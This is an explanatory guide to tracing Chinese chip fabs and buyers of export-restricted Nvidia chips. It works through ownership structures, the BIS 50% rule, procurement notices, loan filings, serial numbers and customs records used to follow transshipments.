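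The images are strong evidence of the plants' existence and size, and of roughly when construction began. They cannot show who operates a building or which process node its chips are made on. For that, the newspaper relied on site visits, where a company's name can sometimes be seen on a gate or a uniform, and on unnamed sources close to the manufacturers. Those sources may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they said.

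Later reports do not always add independent evidence. The Select Committee's 2025 report called Huawei "inextricably linked" with these fabs' operations, but its endnote leads to the Financial Times article, Bloomberg's October 2023 article and the two Baidu posts from the 2024 letter. A tracer should count original sources, which are far fewer here than the documents repeating the claim.

The reported network has kept growing. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described a plan by Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government to build a memory fab in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the alleged network includes 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts and that Huawei denies the network exists. The claims come from the trade publication Blocks & Files, which drew on media reports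 and analysts' posts.

Huawei has an obvious reason to deny the story whether or not it is true. Its denial fits the available ownership records, but a company could supply a fab's engineers, designs and orders without holding any shares, and still truthfully say it did not own the fab. The memory project should be easier to check because ChinaTechNews describes it as a joint venture, which normally means a new company whose shareholders are listed in the register.

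| Claim | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| One Shenzhen state group owns PXW, PST, SwaySure and SiCarrier | Company disclosures cited by the Select Committee | Documented, though the PXW record is from 2022 |
| SiCarrier shares an officer with four other suppliers | Company disclosures from December 2024 | Documented |
| PST, SwaySure and SiEn may be helping Huawei | BIS's listing | An official finding of risk, with the facts unpublished |
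| Huawei considered investing in SiEn | Nikkei Asia, 2021 | A press report about talks, not a deal |
| Former Huawei executives run SwaySure | Online posts cited in the 2024 letter | Weak |
| Huawei runs a fab at Guanlan | Financial Times, 2025 | Unnamed sources and site visits; the images confirm only the buildings |
| Huawei is a partner in SwaySure's new memory fab | Press reports, July 2026 | Unconfirmed |

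It matters who stands behind a fab because the sums involved are large. PST, SwaySure and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, and for nearly all of that time they were not on the Entity List.

### The 50 percent rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule would settle some of these cases from shareholdings alone, but it is not in force in December 2026. BIS issued the rule in late September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The suspension is part of a trade truce, and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will come back unchanged in January.

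BIS's 50% rule, now suspended, would extend Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more, directly or through other firms, by companies on the list. While it is suspended, a subsidiary that is a separate legal company is not restricted just because its parent is listed. The rule also counts owners on BIS's military end-user list and some parties under US sanctions. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that exporters must add such stakes together, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed companies would meet the threshold.

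In longer ownership chains, the test applies at each level, without multiplying the percentages. Suppose company A is on the Entity List and owns 60% of a holding company, B. The rule then covers B, so B's investments count in full. If B owns 30% of a fab and D, another company on the Entity List, owns 20%, their stakes total 50% and the rule covers the fab. Multiplying along the chain would have given A only 18% of the fab (60% of 30%), and A and D together only 38%.

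Now suppose that A cuts its stake in B to 49%, and B has no other listed company among its owners. The rule no longer covers B, so B's 30% of the fab stops counting. Only D's 20% is left, so the rule no longer covers the fab either, even though A's economic interest in the fab has fallen by just over three percentage points. A tracer needs the shareholdings on the day of the sale because small changes like this can determine whether the rule applies.

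The whole company is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its owners. If D had a Footnote 5 designation and A did not, the fab would come under the Footnote 5 controls, even though D holds the smaller stake. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq.

The rule works well for ordinary subsidiaries. SiCarrier is on the Entity List, so once the rule returns, it will automatically cover any foreign company in which SiCarrier holds at least half the shares. In 2025 SiCarrier was reportedly raising $2.8 billion for a 25% stake in one of its subsidiaries. If it owned the whole subsidiary beforehand, it would keep 75%, and the rule would still apply.

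The Affiliates Rule does not extend a listing to sister companies, because coverage passes only from a listed company to the companies it owns. PXW has been on the Entity List since 2022, but it does not own PST or SwaySure. Their parent does, and the parent does not appear to be listed. On the known facts, listed companies owned no part of PST or SwaySure in November 2024, so the rule would not have stopped toolmakers from selling to them had it existed then. BIS had to list each fab by name. It could instead list Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which under the rule would cover every foreign company in which the group owns at least half, including any that have nothing to do with Huawei.

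The rule also does not cover control without shares. National Law Review notes that board seats or management rights do not count towards the 50%, though they may be a reason for more checks. So even if Huawei runs the plant at Guanlan, the rule would not cover it unless listed companies also owned half of the operator. The Select Committee wants restrictions to apply to affiliates of listed Chinese fabs at a threshold lower than 50%. That would cover minority stakes, but would cover sister companies only if BIS defined "affiliate" to include firms with the same parent.

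Whether the Affiliates Rule covers a company also depends on which list its owner is on. The DRAM maker CXMT and its sister company CXJD both belong to Changxin Technology Group. At the time of the committee's report, CXMT was on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies but not on the Entity List, and CXJD was on neither. All five toolmakers sold to CXJD. Even if CXMT had owned CXJD outright, the rule would not have covered CXJD, because the military-company list does not trigger it.

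### When two fabs share a bridge

Ownership matters less if wafers or machines can move freely between two buildings. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. In practice, the bridge makes them one fab with a continuous cleanroom. As of October 2024, one building was on the Entity List and made advanced logic chips, while the other could import equipment for older processes.

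BIS responded that December with a new "red flag", its term for a circumstance that should make a seller investigate before shipping. According to Rhodium Group, the new flag, Red Flag 27, applies when the customer's fab is "physically connected" to one that makes advanced-node chips. Rhodium's analysts read it as requiring sellers to verify that the equipment will not end up on the advanced line. They expect this to be difficult because suppliers have trouble inspecting such sites in China, and they think some suppliers will give up the sale.

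A red flag does not place the second building on the Entity List. BIS publishes its red flags in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, where it states that its guidance does not change the export rules. The warning does affect the seller's knowledge, on which many of those rules depend. A toolmaker that sees a bridge to an advanced fab and asks no questions will find it hard to argue later that it did not know where its machine might be used.

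Satellite images can provide evidence that does not depend on unnamed sources. They may show a bridge between two fabs, and an investigator can compare images from different dates to estimate when it was built. The images will not show whether the bridge carries wafers, pipes or people, but its presence is a reason to ask the supplier what checks it made.

Fabs that are close together but not joined are harder to deal with. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up working with the semiconductor gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin was not on the Entity List at the time and could import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not. Two fabs separated by a street are not physically connected, at least under the wording that Rhodium quotes. Even without a connection, a supplier can deliver a machine to a warehouse, and the buyer can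 later install it in whichever fab it chooses.

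## Finding purchases in Chinese public records

Once a tracer knows a company's Chinese name and who is behind it, they can look for records of what it bought. Chinese public bodies must advertise most of their larger purchases and name the winning suppliers, so even a university's order for two AI chips can turn up online with the model and price. Commercial fabs have no general duty to do this. The AI-chip buyers named below are universities, research institutes, military units and data-centre companies rather than fabs, but their records illustrate how a tracer would read a fab's.

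| Record | Who publishes it | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender call | Public bodies, some state-backed companies | Buyer, budget or ceiling price, specification, deadline | Whether anyone won or delivered |
| Award notice | The same buyers | Winner and price, usually model, quantity and unit price | Delivery, origin of the goods |
| Contract | Public bodies | Line items, delivery dates, payment terms | Proof that the goods arrived |
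| Collateral filing | The bank or leasing company | Borrower, description of the equipment, sometimes value, location and serial numbers | How the goods entered China, and anything not pledged |
| Share prospectus | A company applying to list | Largest suppliers, main equipment, planned spending | Most individual purchases |
| Environmental assessment | A company building or expanding a plant | Products, capacity, types and numbers of machines, chemicals | Usually the suppliers, and what the company later installed |

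### Tender calls, award notices and contracts

China's Government Procurement Law covers government departments and public institutions such as universities and hospitals. The armed forces buy under separate rules but post many tenders too. Civilian buyers seeking open bids post tenders on the China Government Procurement Network or a provincial site.

A call may describe a chip without naming it. Guangxi Government Procurement Cloud Platform's *中医药人工智能研究中心计算服务器采购* (2026), a draft call for a server for an AI research centre in Chinese medicine, sets a ceiling price of 3.705 million yuan and requires 141 GB of memory and 1,979 trillion operations a second, which are the H200's figures. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations, twice the 989 trillion that counts under US rules, because it assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications. The H100 is just as fast but has 80 GB of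 memory, so the memory requirement identifies the chip as an H200. A search for "H200" could miss this call, so investigators search for specifications as well as names.

The details are often in tender documents that outsiders cannot easily get. In a call by Tsinghua University (2025), bidders had eight days to obtain them, and had to pay 100 yuan and submit a registration form, proof of payment, a signed authorisation and a copy of an identity card. The notice period was five working days, on both the national site and Tsinghua's own. Pages like this can disappear, so researchers should save a copy the day they find one.

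Regulations require buyers to publish the result within two working days of choosing a winner, including the winner's name and address, the price, and the model, quantity and unit price of the main goods. Buyers must also publish the contract, except for any state or commercial secrets. One contract from Shanghai Government Procurement (2026), worth 599,130 yuan, includes two Nvidia L20s, a weaker card that Nvidia made for China, at 36,000 yuan each. It schedules delivery between 12 May and 30 July 2026 and makes payment depend on a signed acceptance form, which would prove delivery but is not in the contract.

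Purchases below the threshold for these rules fall under the institution's own rules. Northwestern Polytechnical University's procurement rules (*西北工业大学采购管理办法*, 2025) cover anything paid for from the university's budget, including rentals, which helps explain why rented computing also appears in the university's records.

### Reading the H200 notice

On 21 October 2026 the management school of the same university, in Xi'an, posted a purchase result on its website. It covered two Nvidia "H200 141G PCIe" cards from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology at 437,350 yuan each, or 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) in total. Reuters reported the purchase in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, published by The Straits Times. A search of only the national portal could have missed the notice. It may have been on the university's own site because the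 total is below 1 million yuan, the level at which central government bodies have generally had to follow the full procurement rules.

The notice identifies the item and the buyer. "PCIe" means the plug-in version of the H200, which fits an ordinary server. BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2001, and licence applications to supply it with any goods covered by US export rules face a presumption of denial. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the easier licence review for H200s, in force since January, excludes any deal involving the university.

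The notice gives much less information about the seller and the route. Reuters could not find contact details for Shaanxi Bosuan, so the next step would be to check the company register. The notice does not show where the cards came from, whether they arrived or what they were for. They are very unlikely to be stock from before the ban, because Nvidia began shipping the H200 when US rules already covered chips of its class. But some H200s have entered China under licence since January, and a reseller could have obtained two of them. In that case the export was lawful, and any breach occurred at the resale.

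A product name can reveal little about the hardware inside. Northwestern Polytechnical University's earlier *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Procurement Project* (2025) records the purchase of a "financial analysis experiment cabin" for 638,000 yuan. The model column lists only the supplier's own brand, Yifei, so the notice doesn't show whether the cabin contains an Nvidia card.

### What the larger reviews counted

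The H200 notice was one of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 that Reuters reviewed. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* carries the full report, with enough prices to compare five of the purchases:

| Buyer | Chips | Total (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
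| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

The two A100 prices are within 7% of each other, though the buyers are in different cities. This suggests that the notices describe a real market. The A800 is a slightly cut-down A100, so its higher price is odd. The A100 came in 40 GB and 80 GB versions, which may explain the price difference.

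Reuters also found rentals. In January, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, at 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. Seven months is about 5,100 hours, so the school paid nearly 11 yuan per chip-hour, compared with the 10 yuan that a supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences listed for H800s. At 11 yuan an hour, renting an H200 for about four and a half years would cost as much as buying one of the management school's cards. Rentals are harder to trace because the records contained little information about where the servers were.

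WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese firms, searched more widely. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analyses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific AI chip. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The report also describes twenty purchases in detail and maps 374 firms connected to the deals, from listed companies to one-employee shells.

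These are counts of records and can't be converted into numbers of chips. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-node computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, at 396 million yuan. That is about 835,000 yuan a node, less than the management school paid for two H200s, so most of the nodes are unlikely to be servers with eight top-end chips.

WireScreen's title also claims more than its records show, because they document suppliers agreeing to deliver, but not the deliveries. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) more carefully describes the result as more than 500 instances in which military units sought Nvidia chips by name or specification. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping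 the Chinese military. With so many awards over six years, some very likely led to deliveries, but that is an inference, and some purchases certainly failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military supercomputing centre, had to relist several after the 2022 and 2023 export controls.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, answered that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that China has plenty of its own for military use. He did not dispute in that reply that the sales took place. His point is fair for training the largest models, but some of the uses in the records need few chips. One cyber unit wanted four A100 servers able to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. A few servers could also do useful work on masks at a fab.

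WireScreen also found military buyers asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur, so that the deal looks like a domestic purchase. A search of a fab's purchases could miss such chips if it leaves out Chinese-brand servers.

Broad searches of procurement records find few buyers. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group working with The New York Times, went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. A search focused on one institution finds more. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) used 54 records from seven months at Tsinghua University and found awards for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s.

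### Requests, batches and old stock

The most common mistake is to count a request as a delivery. In 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in China's far west and found plans for about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) compares that total with US officials' estimate that only around 25,000 such chips had reached China. People familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000. Nvidia replied that asking for restricted chips online is far from building a working data centre, and the gap between the planned total and the officials' estimate supports that point.

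NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025) has the same weakness. It reports a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, but several of the largest items are only requests, such as one from a county-owned firm in Jiangsu for 384 H200s. The papers are better evidence of possession. Researchers at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and three universities wrote that they had trained a model on four H200s, which required access to the chips. Engineers at fabs also publish papers and may name their hardware in the methods section.

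In an earlier review, carried by The Straits Times in April 2024, Reuters avoided the problem by counting only tenders with an announced winner. This left ten buyers and eleven sellers from hundreds of documents. The databases covered only a fraction of state purchases, so at least ten buyers awarded contracts, but fewer may have received deliveries.

Quantities can also be missing. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *【西安交通大学国家人工智能产教融合创新平台人工智能算力集群】采购需求* gives the quantity of a computing cluster as "one batch", with a ceiling of 27 million yuan. The ceiling limits how much the university could have bought, but it also covers storage, switches and software.

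The Jinan case has both this problem and an ambiguous model name. On 17 June 2026 the Shandong Computing Center, a supercomputing centre in Jinan on the Entity List since 2021, announced the winner of a 148,500-yuan ($22,000) order. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found two products listed in the announcement, "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", in a quantity of "one batch". The brand column contained only the supplier's brand, Yixin. The DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer that Nvidia sells openly in China.

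The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that the RTX 5090 has reached $5,300 on the Korean grey market. If the centre paid a similar price, the order covered at most three cards, because a fourth would have left only $800 of the total price for the DGX Spark.

The name "RTX 5090" is also ambiguous. The standard card needs a licence for China, but Nvidia also makes the RTX 5090 D and D v2 for the Chinese market, and a clerk might well shorten either name to "RTX 5090". Beijing reportedly blocked imports of the D v2 in May, a month before the award, which would make that variant slightly less likely. But Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough, says China* notes that the report came from a single outlet, which was still checking it. Dealers could also have sold cards already in the country. The variant hardly matters for this buyer, because it is on the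 Entity List and sellers would need a licence to supply it with even the versions made for China. For an unlisted fab making older chips, whether the seller needed a licence could depend on the variant.

Some chips may also have been in China before the rules changed. Nvidia gave this explanation in response to the 2024 review, saying that the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used old stock. Old stock could still explain purchases of the A100, which Nvidia could sell freely in China until 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026) describes a Beihang purchase of four A100s as late as March 2026. Those chips could have come in a second-hand machine. Old stock cannot explain purchases of Blackwell chips, which have always needed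 a licence for China.

### Loan filings and serial numbers

Many data-centre companies borrow against their servers or lease them. China's central bank runs a registry of equipment used as security. Under the Civil Code, a lender that does not register its claim can lose the machine to someone who buys it in good faith, so banks and leasing companies have a strong reason to register. They also have a reason to describe the equipment precisely. Users search the registry by the borrower's name, so a tracer first needs to identify the companies in the corporate group.

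A filing with a serial number can identify a machine even if it does not name the chip. The lookup goes like this:

1. Find the borrower's filings and copy the serial numbers.
2. Enter each number on the server maker's public warranty or product page, which returns a model name.
3. Match the model name to the maker's catalogue to see which chips it contains.
4. Ask the maker who first bought the machine, and when.

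Bloomberg followed these steps in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, published in The Straits Times. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for diversion. In November 2026 a Shanghai firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged equipment for a 96 million yuan loan. Bloomberg traced one serial number to a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, which Taiwan's Gigabyte had built. The fourth step failed because Gigabyte would not name the first buyer. Another firm at the same data centre had disclosed 32 servers with H200s but gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace them further.

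New York Times reporters used the method on a larger scale, as described in The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). They read hundreds of pages of filings that described "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" without naming Nvidia, and checked the serial numbers against Super Micro's and Gigabyte's websites. They identified nearly 400 servers at three companies. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

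Reuters searched the same registry and counted up to 764 servers and modules with a declared value of $270 million (*Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, The Straits Times). The total consists of 512 leased servers and 252 modules that a company in Wuhu pledged to a bank. The Times's count includes servers at the same Wuhu company, so adding the two totals would probably count some servers twice. Reuters warns that its values cover assets under financing, not necessarily separate purchases. A refinanced server can appear twice.

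Reuters did not conclude that the servers held banned chips, and one filing it cited shows why this is hard to determine without serial numbers. The filing covers 128 servers with eight processors each and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". That figure is almost certainly the speed of a single Nvidia chip, 989 trillion operations a second, with the wrong unit. But the H100, H200 and H800 all have that speed, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until late 2023.

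A serial number may lead to the wrong machine. US prosecutors allege that smugglers moved the serial numbers of Super Micro servers onto dummy machines before sending the real servers to China. A matching number in a loan file shows what the maker built under that number and what the borrower claimed to own. The borrower is less likely to have invented the machine because the lender had money at stake, but the lender may not have inspected the rack.

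Nvidia did not answer either newspaper's questions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that the company had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The filings are consistent with his statement, because servers often pass through several firms before reaching a data centre. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies in the Times's report.

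A fab that leases or borrows against its chipmaking tools or servers should leave the same kind of filing. The published searches have all concerned data-centre companies, so searching for fabs is an obvious next step. The tracer would probably have to ask the toolmaker to identify a scanner's or etcher's serial number, though.

### Prospectuses and environmental assessments

A chipmaker that wants to list in mainland China has to publish a prospectus, normally covering three years. It usually names the five largest suppliers for each year with the amounts, gives the book value of the main equipment and sets out what the company will buy with the money it raises. This is good evidence of large commercial relationships but poor evidence that the company bought a particular machine, because the largest supplier may be a trading company and a few servers would be too small to show. Companies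 can also ask to withhold names as state or commercial secrets, and the prospectus then lists only "Supplier A". After listing, annual reports often give only the top five suppliers' combined share of purchases.

An environmental assessment is more useful for learning what is inside a plant. Chinese law requires one before construction begins, and the local authorities publish it with any secrets removed. For a fab, it typically gives the wafer size, monthly capacity, production steps, number of machines of each type and yearly chemical use. An expansion normally needs a new assessment, so a series of them can show how a fab has grown.

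The assessment describes a plan, usually filed before the company buys most of the machines. The company has some reason to ask for more capacity than it will use at first, because exceeding the approved amount could mean going through the process again. An entry such as "Lithography machine, 12 units" also leaves out the supplier and model, which the export rules depend on. A tracer can take the machine types from the assessment and then look for the suppliers in tender results.

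### Counting the machines in fab tenders

The procurement law that makes universities' purchases public does not cover companies, even state-owned ones. A fab can negotiate directly with a toolmaker, and it has little reason to hold a tender for an advanced scanner that only one or two companies make. But many Chinese fabs have state investors, and Commerce Ministry rules require some purchases of imported machinery to go through international tenders on a public electronic platform. The results usually list the buyer, machine, winning bidder, manufacturer and manufacturer's country. Analysts at Chinese brokerages collect these results, sort the machines by type and count how many were bought from Chinese suppliers.

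Chinese toolmakers won 47.25% of foundries' equipment tenders from January to August 2023, according to a Huatai Securities analysis cited in Utmel's *Chinese Chip Equipment Makers Thrive Amid US Restrictions*. Sumability's *China Ramps Up Domestic Chip Equipment Purchases* (2023) puts their share at 36% for March and April alone. However, Chinese companies held only 14% of the domestic equipment market that year, according to the Select Committee.

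Much of the gap probably comes from counting tenders instead of money. If a fab buys nine Chinese cleaning machines at $3 million each and one foreign scanner at $70 million, Chinese suppliers win 90% of the orders but only 28% of the spending. The tenders are also a biased sample because they leave out direct purchases, which probably include many of the most expensive foreign machines.

Estimates of the Chinese share of equipment for 2025 differ too. *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, 2026), an analysis for the brokerage Bernstein, puts it at 21%, up from 16% in 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2%, and TrendForce cites an industry association's figure of 35%. A tracer who takes 2024 from one source and 2025 from another could therefore mistake a difference between sources for a surge. All agree that lithography is a weak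 point. TrendForce also reports, citing the news outlet Anue, that the Chinese toolmaker Piotech doubled its share of one kind of deposition machine on YMTC's memory lines, from 15% to 30%. A figure for a single chipmaker is the level of detail a tracer wants, but this one is second-hand.

An accurate count of orders can still mislead if it combines machines with parts. Reuters found in public procurement data that state-affiliated bodies had placed a record 421 orders in 2025 for Chinese lithography machines and parts, worth around 850 million yuan, as Daily Sabah reported. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* attributes the orders to chipmakers, but "state-affiliated" could also include universities and research institutes. It correctly notes that the total mixes new machines with spare parts. The average order was about 2 million yuan ($290,000),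 and a production scanner costs many times that, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

Government policy may now be making tenders a less reliable guide to what fabs buy. Chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity have to show through their tenders that at least half of the equipment is Chinese, according to Reuters' sources cited in Kaohoon International's *China Imposes 50% Domestic Equipment Mandate for Chipmakers*. Beijing has not published the rule. Officials reportedly apply it most strictly to older processes and make exceptions for advanced lines. If these reports are right, fabs have a reason to buy Chinese machines through public tenders and foreign ones privately, and the Chinese share of tenders would rise faster than the Chinese share of installed machines.

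It is unclear whether fabs now disclose less than they used to. They have a motive, since American officials and legislators read these records and a fab could lose a supplier if it publishes an order. WireScreen found that military buyers made more efforts to disguise purchases after the controls. No known count of fabs' notices over time settles the question for them, and the record number of lithography orders in 2025 shows that plenty of data was still public. Even a fall in a fab's notices would not prove that it was disclosing less, because it might be buying less. A better test is to compare the value of the fab's published awards with the equipment spending in its accounts. If spending holds steady while the awards dwindle, the fab has probably stopped publishing them.

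## Following shipments through intermediaries

An award notice usually names the buyer and the firm that sold to it, but not the seller's own suppliers. Shipping records sometimes show the earlier sellers, because goods need paperwork each time they cross a border. Investigators have used these records to follow AI chips and servers through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China, though none of the published cases leads to a fab. For chipmaking machines, the public data are mostly monthly totals by country and province, which can suggest which fab received the machines but rarely identify it.

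### What the papers record

A carrier issues a bill of lading, or an air waybill for a flight, when it takes charge of the goods. This document lists the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the places of loading and unloading, the date, the weight, the number of packages and a short description of the goods. The importer or exporter also files a customs declaration, which adds the product code, quantity, declared value, country of origin and often the cost of freight and insurance.

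Most countries use the same first six digits in their product codes, then add their own. Servers usually fall under heading 8471, graphics cards under 8471 or 8473, and chipmaking machines under 8486. China splits lithography machines further, into 8486.20.31 for "step and repeat aligners" and 8486.20.39 for others, according to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*. No code is specific to AI chips, so an H100 card can share a code with a cheap graphics card. Investigators therefore search the descriptions for model names and check the value per unit.

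Data firms sell access to these records, but coverage is patchy. Panjiva sells American import records with the date, supplier, customer and 43 other fields. It lists only seven import shipments for Nvidia itself. The American records on sale come from ships' manifests, and AI chips usually travel by air. Companies can also ask US customs to hide their names.

Shipment records that name the companies involved can be bought for Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Indonesia, among others. China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore generally publish only totals. An investigator can therefore see an individual shipment into China only if the country it left sells its export records.

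Some routes don't appear in any of these sources. The Wire China describes one, based on court records. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs. Hao Global's representative told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A logistics company took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The records that data firms sell probably don't cover any leg of that journey.

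### Matching two legs

Suppose a tracer finds these two entries in Vietnamese customs data. The figures are invented, but realistic for servers with eight H100s.

| | Into Vietnam | Out of Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March | 19 March |
| Sender | Server maker in Taiwan | Company V |
| Receiver | Company V | Trading firm in Hong Kong |
| Description | Server, 8 × H100 | Computer server |
| Quantity | 10 | 10 |
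| Gross weight | 1,300 kg | 1,310 kg |
| Declared value | $2.60 million | $2.75 million |

Company V's name connects the two legs. The dates are in the right order and leave little time to install and use the servers. Each server weighs 130 kg on the way in and 131 kg on the way out, a difference that new packing could explain. The value rises by 6%, a plausible margin for a middleman. The second description doesn't mention the chips, but $275,000 is far too high a price for an ordinary server.

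This still doesn't prove that the same ten machines left, because every server of that model weighs the same. The tracer next has to list everything else Company V imported and exported. If these ten were its only servers of that weight and price, the match is strong. If Company V also imported 200 similar servers without restricted chips, the ten that left could have come from those. Traders also split and combine consignments, so the tracer should compare running totals as well as single entries.

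The same shipment can also appear twice, once in the exporting country's records and again in the importing country's, so an analyst can mistakenly count it as two. The two recorded values may differ by a few percent because import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values often do not.

Serial numbers give a firmer match. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Bloomberg checked the serial numbers of 22 servers in Chinese filings with a source familiar with their original sale. Dell had sold the servers to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, and they were later held by a Shanghai data-centre firm. This connects the first buyer to the last holder without shipping records, but how the servers reached Shanghai remains unclear. Aperia denies wrongdoing. The servers held H800s, which Nvidia could sell to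 China until late 2023, so the legality of the transfer depends partly on its date.

Intermediaries can make shipments harder to match. Transit hubs consolidate, store, relabel and re-invoice cargo, and issue new export documents, according to the White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a paper about goods bound for the United States. Each of these activities also has ordinary commercial uses. The paper acknowledges that a shift in trade towards such hubs does not show that all the displaced trade was illegal.

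How well a shipment can be traced depends heavily on whether the intermediary can be identified. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth a total of $642,060. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam sent 8 and then 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. Elb is a purchasing subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai, and Etron Vietnam appears to belong to the same group, so the sender, the receiver and the likely parent can all be identified.

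In Malaysia, the shipment can be traced back only to United Despatch Agent, a freight company that the records list as the shipper in place of the supplier. The investigators found other Malaysian firms that had imported A100s from India, but only the product and the approximate date link those imports to this shipment. The recipient was a little-known company in Chengdu's high-tech zone. The investigators suggest that the chips may have benefited a Huawei computing centre in the city, but the recipient's address is weak evidence for that.

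One of the Malaysian consignments was described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand. The investigators suspect a disguise, but a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, since anyone hiding an H100 would presumably leave out "H100". The other description, "A100 GPU baseboard", does not specify the number of chips, and one baseboard can hold several.

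### C4ADS's three routes

The broadest published study of these routes, C4ADS (2026), was released on 9 September. It uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to describe three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

| Route | Period | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases by universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
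| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
| Importers with unclear owners | 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion of imports by one company, Megaspeed |

These sums measure different things and should not be added together. A chip in the first row could have entered China in one of the shipments in the second row. The third row covers Nvidia hardware that arrived in Southeast Asia, whether or not it was shipped onward.

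Chips obtained through the university route cost an average of about 213,000 yuan ($30,000) each. They were often buried in large orders from many suppliers, and regional resellers with no known authorisation from Nvidia handled many of the deals. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four examples of such purchases, but they are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. Only one is an awarded contract for a named restricted GPU, covering four A100s for a state telecoms institute. Of the other three, one is a tender with no winner yet, one names a network switch but no GPU, and one lists only a "facial recognition server".

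The shipments in the second route averaged $268,000, about the price of a single server with eight H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports what made C4ADS suspicious of them:

- **Round values.** Some declared import values ended in rows of zeros. Real prices seldom do, especially after currency conversion. However, firms also estimate values for goods they send out for testing or repair.
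- **Missing costs and weights.** Some valuable shipments had no entry for freight, insurance or weight. A carrier has to weigh its cargo, so somebody knew the figure, but a data firm may simply not have received it. It is worth checking whether other shipments in the same dataset have the same gaps.
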